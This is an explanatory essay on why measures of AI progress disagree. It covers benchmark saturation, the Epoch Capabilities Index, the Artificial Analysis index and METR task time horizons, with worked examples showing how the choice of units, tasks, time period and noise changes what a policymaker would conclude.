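# Which measure of AI progress should guide policy when the measures disagree

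## How AI progress is measured and how the measures can disagree

Researchers measure AI progress by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing the results. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions scored by the share a model answers correctly. Two other kinds of measure build on benchmarks. A composite capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and a time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Governments, AI companies and forecasters use all of these measures to judge how fast AI is advancing, and the measures sometimes disagree.

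An official might have to decide how soon a country needs a rule for AI systems that can carry out long software projects unaided, when drafting the rule will take two years. One published chart shows exam scores levelling off at around 90%, as if the technology were nearing its limit. Another shows an index climbing in a straight line. A third shows the length of task that models can complete doubling every few months, in a steepening curve. The official could conclude from the exam chart alone that there is no hurry, or from the task-length chart alone that the rule is already late. Part of this conflict concerns AI itself, but a good deal of it comes from how people build and draw the charts. The official has to separate the two before choosing a date.

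### What each measure reports

A model's score on a single benchmark is a percentage. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, is a multiple-choice exam across subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing earns 25%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Charts of such scores usually follow the frontier, the best score that any model has reached up to a given date, so the line never falls.

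MMLU is now saturated: the best models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models tie at a low score, the benchmark is stagnant instead, and better models may spread out on it again. The paper measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. For example, the result is 0.78 when the gap is half its standard error and 0.02 when it is twice its standard error. The paper counts 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the sample reached that level.

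That count is uncertain. The formula takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it tests only whether the top models are tied. Some of the 29 may be stagnant. Akhtar and colleagues also treated a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to stop very large test sets from dominating. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

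A composite index avoids saturation by combining overlapping easy and hard benchmarks, so that some of them always separate the current models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, works rather like a chess rating. A statistical model estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark from all the scores together. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The index can be used to compare differences between scores, and to compare the slope in one period with the slope in another. It doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5, because a different choice of anchors would give a different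 percentage.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the tasks take a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results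 on the rest.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a measure is its value at a given date. Its rate is how much the value changes per month or year, and its acceleration is a change in the rate. Arguments about AI progress often shift from one of these to another. Two analyses can agree on the rate but differ widely on the level.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's original calculation treats as exact. The speed of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published horizon of ten hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Stronger people may also have attempted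 the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the speed too. Still, a rule that takes effect when models reach a ten-hour horizon relies on the horizon itself, which is the less certain of the two estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) relies on the same distinction when it proposes a trigger based on how fast an index rises, on the ground that a measure can miss parts of real-world performance and still show a change of pace.

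The natural way to state the rate of exponential growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(t/T) in t months. It grows by a factor of 2 each year if the doubling time is twelve months, by 4 if it is six months, and by 8 if it is four months. METR's older estimate of seven months comes to about 3.3 times a year, as *METR Time Horizons* notes.

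Small differences in doubling time can determine whether the official's rule is in force soon enough. Suppose that models now have a horizon of ten hours and that the rule must be in force before they reach 160 hours, a working month, which is four doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, models will reach 160 hours in 28 months, and a rule that takes two years to draft will be ready four months early. If each doubling takes four months, they will reach it in 16 months, and the rule will be eight months late.

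The choice of axis can hide or exaggerate acceleration on a chart. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, reached at regular intervals, form a curve that bends sharply upward. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the same values form a straight line, which would bend upward only if the doubling time shortened. "Acceleration" therefore has two meanings, because the step from 4 to 8 hours is larger than the step from 2 to 4 when measured in hours but the same size when measured in doublings.

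### Four invented models on three charts

The models in this table are fictitious. Each appears six months after the one before and improves on it by the same step.

| Model | Month of release | Benchmark score | Composite index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 140 | 1 hour |
| B | 6 | 82% | 145 | 2 hours |
| C | 12 | 95% | 150 | 4 hours |
| D | 18 | 99% | 155 | 8 hours |

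The benchmark score rises by 32 points, then 13, then 4, and a newspaper could fairly report that progress is stalling. The index rises by 5 points every time. The horizon grows by one hour, then two, then four, which looks like rapid acceleration on a linear axis. All three measures rank the models in the same order and describe the same steady improvement. The relationship between the index and the horizon is realistic. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon.

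The benchmark column flattens because scores follow an S-shaped curve. A model far too weak for the test scores near the floor, a model far too strong scores near 100%, and extra capability adds many points only in between. If model D had improved on model C by two steps instead of one, the pace would have doubled. The index would be 160 and the horizon 16 hours. The benchmark score would be 99.8%, which is about two more right answers than before on a 200-question exam, so anyone who watched only the benchmark would miss the largest jump in the series.

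### Four sources of disagreement

Measures of AI progress disagree because they use different units, contain different tasks, and produce statistically noisy results, and because success on tests is not the same as success in real work. Each of these four causes needs a different remedy.

In the invented series, the measures disagree only because they use different units, so converting the units removes the disagreement. The same may be roughly true of the real charts. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of METR's horizons are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also notes that the logarithm of the horizon correlated highly with the ECI until METR's measure saturated.

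The conversion is only approximate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AI models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten. This means that doublings of human time don't form an interval scale, on which equal differences always stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. The essay on the missing y-axis argues that no current measure of AI capability has an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, but the equal spacing of its points comes from the statistical model that produces them.

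When the two measures disagree because they test different tasks, both may be right. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The ECI covers more subjects, so a specialised model that excels in its own field can still score low. If coding improves much faster than another skill, converting units will not and should not reconcile the two measures.

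The tasks within a single measure also change over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR had measured on both its original set of tasks and the larger set that followed in January 2026. Models that differed by one doubling on the old set differed by about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. In METR's (2026) figures, the new tasks likewise shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from about 165 days to 131. The new estimate may well be better, and it falls within the old estimate's range of 129 to 211 days, but some of the apparent speedup came from changing the tasks.

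Measurements become noisier as models approach the limit of a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress even at the faster published rates. When the estimate was about 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved it to eight or 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Composite indices have the same problem if they include too few hard benchmarks. In the toy model from *a benchmark is a sensor*, a single benchmark score below the ceiling determines a model's index value to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points. More and harder tasks reduce this kind of disagreement, but until they exist,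 a gap between two measures may be only noise.

More precise measurement would not close the gap between METR's tests and real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions, and have answers that a computer can check. Jobs mostly involve other people, shifting goals and unwritten background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, without an experienced colleague's context, could do in two hours. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of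 them useful. An official who regulates software agents should draw quite different lessons from these results than one who plans for unemployment.

### The underlying trend

Policymakers usually need to know the underlying trend, the lasting rate of improvement that a measure should show once noise and one-off jumps are removed. Analysts don't observe this trend directly. They infer it by choosing a measure, a scale and a period, then fitting a line to scores from particular dates.

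The choice of period alone can shorten the doubling time by a third. METR's doubling time is 196.5 days over its whole record, which starts with models from 2019, and 130.8 days for models from 2023 onward, using the same tasks and method. The longer figure means growth of about 3.6 times a year and the shorter one about 6.9 times. Both are correct for their periods, but treating the shorter one as the underlying trend assumes that whatever changed after 2023 will last, and the data so far cannot show whether it will.

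Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 points on the ECI, above what Epoch AI's earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. One score above the trend may be due to chance, a one-time jump, or the start of faster progress, and these can't be distinguished on the day of release. In simulations by Epoch AI, the statistical framework behind the ECI, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out, could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. However, those simulations used artificial data with a single abrupt change in pace, and a real acceleration may be gradual, which would make it harder to date.

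## Composite capability indices

Nobody runs every AI model on every benchmark. The oldest models came out years before the hardest benchmarks, and researchers have little reason to run new models on old benchmarks where they would all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Averaging each model's available scores would be misleading, because a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could rank above a strong one tested only on hard benchmarks.

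Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and adjusts for it. The testing company Artificial Analysis instead chooses a small set of benchmarks, runs every model on all of them and takes a weighted average. Either method can rank current models, but the two differ much more as records of progress, because harder tests keep replacing easier ones.

### How the ECI puts scattered scores on one scale

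The ECI rests on one equation, which gives the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply the expected score rises with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a share between 0 and 1, which produces the S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above it scores 88%.

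The equation comes from item response theory, a statistical approach to testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together from patterns of scores. Exam boards apply it to individual questions, but Epoch AI applies it to each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Researchers can observe only the scores, so a computer has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the scores the equation predicts and the actual scores. A mild penalty on extreme values keeps estimates based on few scores from becoming too large or too small. Missing scores add nothing to the sum, so researchers don't have to guess them.

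In the following invented example, models P and R have no exam in common, but model Q took both.

| Model | Easy exam | Hard exam | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not taken | 50% | 3 |

Suppose that both exams have a slope of 1 and that the easy exam has a difficulty of 0. By the equation, a model that scores s has a capability ln(s/(1 − s)) units above the exam's difficulty. On the easy exam, P's score of 73% gives it a capability of 1, and Q's 88% gives it a capability of 2. Q scored 27% on the hard exam, which puts its capability one unit below that exam's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. R scored 50% on the hard exam, so its capability is also 3. R is two units more capable than P, although its score is 23 percentage points lower.

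The comparison between R and P depends on Q. If Q's developer had trained it for the hard exam and it had scored 50%, the exam would seem easier, with a difficulty of 2, and R's lead over P would shrink to one unit. The lead also depends on the hard exam's slope. R leads by 1.5 units if the slope is 2 and by 3 units if it is 0.5, and two scores are not enough to determine which slope is right. That is why Epoch AI needs many models with overlapping results and gives no score to a model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

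The fit leaves the units open. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. The paper settled the matter by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead uses its two anchors, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 2.65. With those two as anchors, the conversion would be

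ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81)

One of the paper's units would then be worth about 24 points, and GPT-4, at 1.60 on the paper's scale, would score 125. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's figures, lists GPT-4 at 122 on the current index, which Epoch AI fits to much more data.

Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently, although Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it. Epoch AI's documentation once listed 41 benchmarks. Bogaart and colleagues reported seven additions in July 2026, and the total is now above 50. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* noted that the record was 163 before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with a first score of 169. No single benchmark could have tracked the frontier from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026, a rise of 52 points in 44 months, or about 14 points a year.

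### How soon an index would reveal a change of pace

The researchers first estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To check whether a few benchmarks were driving the result, they dropped some at random and refitted the model 100 times. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on any one benchmark. But all 100 samples came from the same pool, so the check could not reveal whether the whole pool underrepresented a skill. The choice of period affected the rate more than the choice of benchmarks did, since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42.

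Combining tests also reduces noise. The researchers used about 60% of the models with METR time horizons to fit a line between composite capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon. The line explained 85% of the variation among the remaining models. For single benchmarks with enough data to repeat the exercise, the median was 62%. Some of them did better than the composite, but on far fewer models.

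To look for acceleration, the researchers fit two straight lines to the frontier scores, using software to select the date where the lines meet. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. If the ratio passes a set threshold, the method flags acceleration.

They tested this on artificial data with a known answer. In a typical run, capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while 30 invented benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They tested each invented model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. The delay of two to three months before an alarm assumes moderate noise and an acceleration shared by all models. Raising the noise from half that level to four times as much made the delay about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

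False alarms are a bigger problem. On artificial data with no change of pace, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and then the method raises an alarm. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, the chance rises only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or about 23%. That may justify asking companies for more data, but hardly an emergency rule. The paper recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation. On the real scores, the method found a slope ratio of 1.95 in 2024, just below the threshold of 2.

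### Averaging a chosen basket

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is much simpler to calculate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in the current version, 5.0.1, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each group counts for 25% of the overall score. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four groups, for an overall score of 26.0.

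This design has two advantages. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under uniform conditions, so it has no gaps to fill and does not rely on scores from developers. Readers can also see the weights and change them if they disagree. The company itself changes the weights in its indices for particular professions. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% to long tasks with tools and 25% to business knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

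Even when an index publishes its weights, a test's influence also depends on how its score is scaled. The result of AA-Briefcase, a test built on office projects that last several weeks, is a chess-style rating, not a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 before applying a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000, the same gain would add 1.5 points.

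The greater difficulty for anyone following a trend is that the benchmarks in the index change. When Artificial Analysis replaces a benchmark, a model's index moves by the benchmark's weight times the difference between the model's new and old scores. For example, if a model scored 90% on a benchmark with a weight of 10% and scores 30% on its replacement, its index drops by 6 points although the model is the same. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index in 2026, four of them in September. Some made only small repairs to the grading, but of the nine benchmarks in the June version, only AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had not been replaced by a harder edition or another test by October.

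The published records show the effect. The August 2025 figure comes from datamager, a blogger who rebuilt the index's history from archived web pages, and the January 2026 figure comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. SentiSense reported the score just before the September revision, and the other figures come from announcements by Artificial Analysis (2026).

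| Date | Leading model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 69 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| September 2026, before revision | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| September 2026, after revision | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |

A line through these records would suggest that AI got worse in a year when it improved rapidly. Scores for individual models show the same breaks. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in Artificial Analysis's August update and 51 in version 4.3 a month later.

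Rescoring the older models on the new basket removes the sudden drop but does not restore the old trend, because the size of the gain from one model to the next also depends on the basket. On its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the old basket, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 9 September, on the revised basket, Artificial Analysis had Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Nearly two of those points came from the harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with a weight of 10%, on which Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. Another two came from AA-Omniscience, where Astra made up answers much less often than Sol.

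Item response theory handles new tests better than averaging does. Suppose that model R in the earlier example takes a third exam and scores 5%. Its average falls from 50% to 27.5%, but its estimated capability stays at 3 and the new exam gets a difficulty of about 6. datamager used this approach to replay four periods of Artificial Analysis' results, holding the scores of older models fixed while adding new benchmarks. This kept the old scores from changing, whereas one revision had moved the company's own figures by about 30% on average. But fixing old scores also preserves any errors in them. Epoch AI refits everything together, so later evidence can correct an old score, but past values of the ECI keep shifting slightly.

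Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory and is meant to stay comparable over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts progress with this newer index but still compares today's leading models with the weighted average. This split is sensible because the weighted average's basket of tests changes. A recently updated basket suits a buyer who needs a model for office work this month, but an official who wants to know whether progress has sped up since last year should not compare scores from different versions of the basket.

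### Hidden weights and uncertain first estimates

The ECI has no explicit weights, but some benchmarks still count far more than others. A benchmark is most informative about a model's capability where its curve is steep. At a score of s, the slope of the curve is α_b × s(1 − s), and in a least-squares fit a benchmark's influence on the model's estimate is roughly proportional to the square of that slope. So if a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another with the same α_b, the first has about 28 times as much influence. This is statistically right, but it makes a new model's ECI depend mainly on tests that are moderately hard for today's best models, and so on which tests researchers have recently chosen to build.

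Those tests lean towards maths and coding. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the paper, three were in maths, one in coding and one in science. The full collection was broader, but much of the breadth came from older question-answering tests that no longer affect the frontier. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that the eight benchmarks most typical of that group had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges a likely bias towards maths and reasoning, and notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. Adding several similar coding tests could have much the same effect, and the index would then rise with coding even if other skills did not improve.

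Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in maths does as well in maths as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall. If the overall index starts rising faster, the separate indices can help show whether one field is responsible. They are only a partial remedy because they don't cover law, medicine or office work.

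A single number also hides differences between models of similar strength. In the paper, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The Policy Lab's rebuild scored each model on four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question answering. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-number version did. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled, too little to produce a single answer without strong assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human comparison groups differently.

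Developers' own results are another weak point. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered several of GPT-6 Astra's published results within about a day of announcing the model. Epoch AI accepts that companies may select flattering results and can train for particular benchmarks. It tries to reduce the effect of selective reporting by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. The paper checked for both problems by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they do not. Models were 0.12 units stronger on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress at the paper's average rate, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is reassuring about the field as a whole, though one company could still inflate one model's score.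 Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail the best closed ones.

These problems are worst in the first weeks after a release, when a new model may have only a handful of results. In the data Vyas compiled for *LLM Benchmarks*, the median model had results on eight benchmarks, and some had results on only four. The results that matter most come from the hardest tests, whose difficulty is uncertain because few models have done well on them. Vyas suspects that the method overestimates their difficulty. If so, the first models to succeed on such a test will score too high until others also succeed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that range equals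 about six months of progress at the average pace since GPT-4. A lead of two or three points at launch is therefore weak evidence that one company has pulled ahead.

Epoch AI states that scores may shift slightly with each refit, even for models with no new results, and that it may revisit the two anchor values. A rule that names an ECI score would also need to specify the edition of the index and who produced it. Anthropic, for instance, has adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index built largely on its own benchmarks, and that index's scores are not comparable with the public ones.

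## Task time horizons

ECI scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but a time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which anyone can picture. This has helped make METR's chart famous. Even *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But measuring those hours requires timing people as they do the tasks, and most of the measure's difficulties come from that requirement.

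### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, starting with 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 single steps of a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the right kind of file from four names. The second has 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. The third has seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

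The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

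Next, AI agents, which are models plus software that lets them use tools and work through many steps, attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they based the pass mark on human performance. METR now runs each agent six times per task, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating, which helps explain why a measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks.

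A computer then fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. METR fits h and β so that the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the results. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes each task's difficulty from the human times, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI scores. To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates.

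### The 50% and 80% horizons

A hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, with task length measured in base-2 logarithms so that each unit is one doubling.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

For a success rate of 80%, the expression inside σ has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. If β were 1.2, success would fall twice as sharply as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes.

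Real models have shallow curves like the one in the table. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, records METR's launch figures for GPT-5 as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

One possible reason is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay. If it did, an agent that completed half of two-hour tasks would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider. The most likely reason is that a given model fails some tasks whatever their length and is well suited to others. Nguyen and Fithian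 found that when one AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve.

An official who needs dependable work might ask for the 99% horizon. For the invented agent it would be 36 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a great many very short tasks, and METR says a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty had a faulty scorer that rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

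The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at nearly the same long-run pace. Kwa and colleagues found that the first doubled every 207 days and the second every 204. The two can still grow by different amounts in a single release. By tdo's figures, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than that of its predecessor o3, while its 80% horizon was only 25% longer.

### Doubling times and the periods they cover

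The paper's doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) is the source of the widely quoted seven months. It covers models from 2019 to early 2025, a period in which the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, almost twelve doublings. The original report also said that the horizon might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported that estimate.

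In January 2026, METR released a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR published doubling times in days for the old and new versions, with 95% confidence intervals where it had calculated them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
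| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by 44% on the original tasks, while changing the tasks cuts the doubling time since 2024 by 19%. METR did not rerun the three earliest models, so the first row of the new version also relies on their old results, and combining old and new results could by itself bend the trend line.

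The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its later end. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. At the start of January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month, its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes.

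Estimates for a single year are even less reliable. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models. These two competent readings of METR's data for the same year differ by 42 days. The 135-day estimate for 2025 looks like a clear acceleration from 185 days but little change from 143.

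METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. Models need 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. They would get there in early 2028 at the pace since 2019, in mid-2027 at the pace since 2023, and in January 2027 at the pace since 2024. Kwa and colleagues originally projected mid-2028 to mid-2031.

All these projections assume exponential growth. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. METR also rejects an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, for now because the data show no slowdown and tiny changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but growth could still level off.

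### Long tasks and wide intervals

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from about 21 hours to about 12. But within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the task suite had so few long tasks that the model never solved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. METR calculates the interval by refitting the curve thousands of times on random resamples of its tasks and runs. Some resamples contain hardly any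 of those five tasks, so they have little evidence to limit how high the estimated horizon can go.

That result was compatible with the existing trend, despite the stir it caused. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon should have risen to between seven and eight hours, well inside the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless took the result as a reason to expect much longer horizons. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March it was over 100 hours, partly because agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

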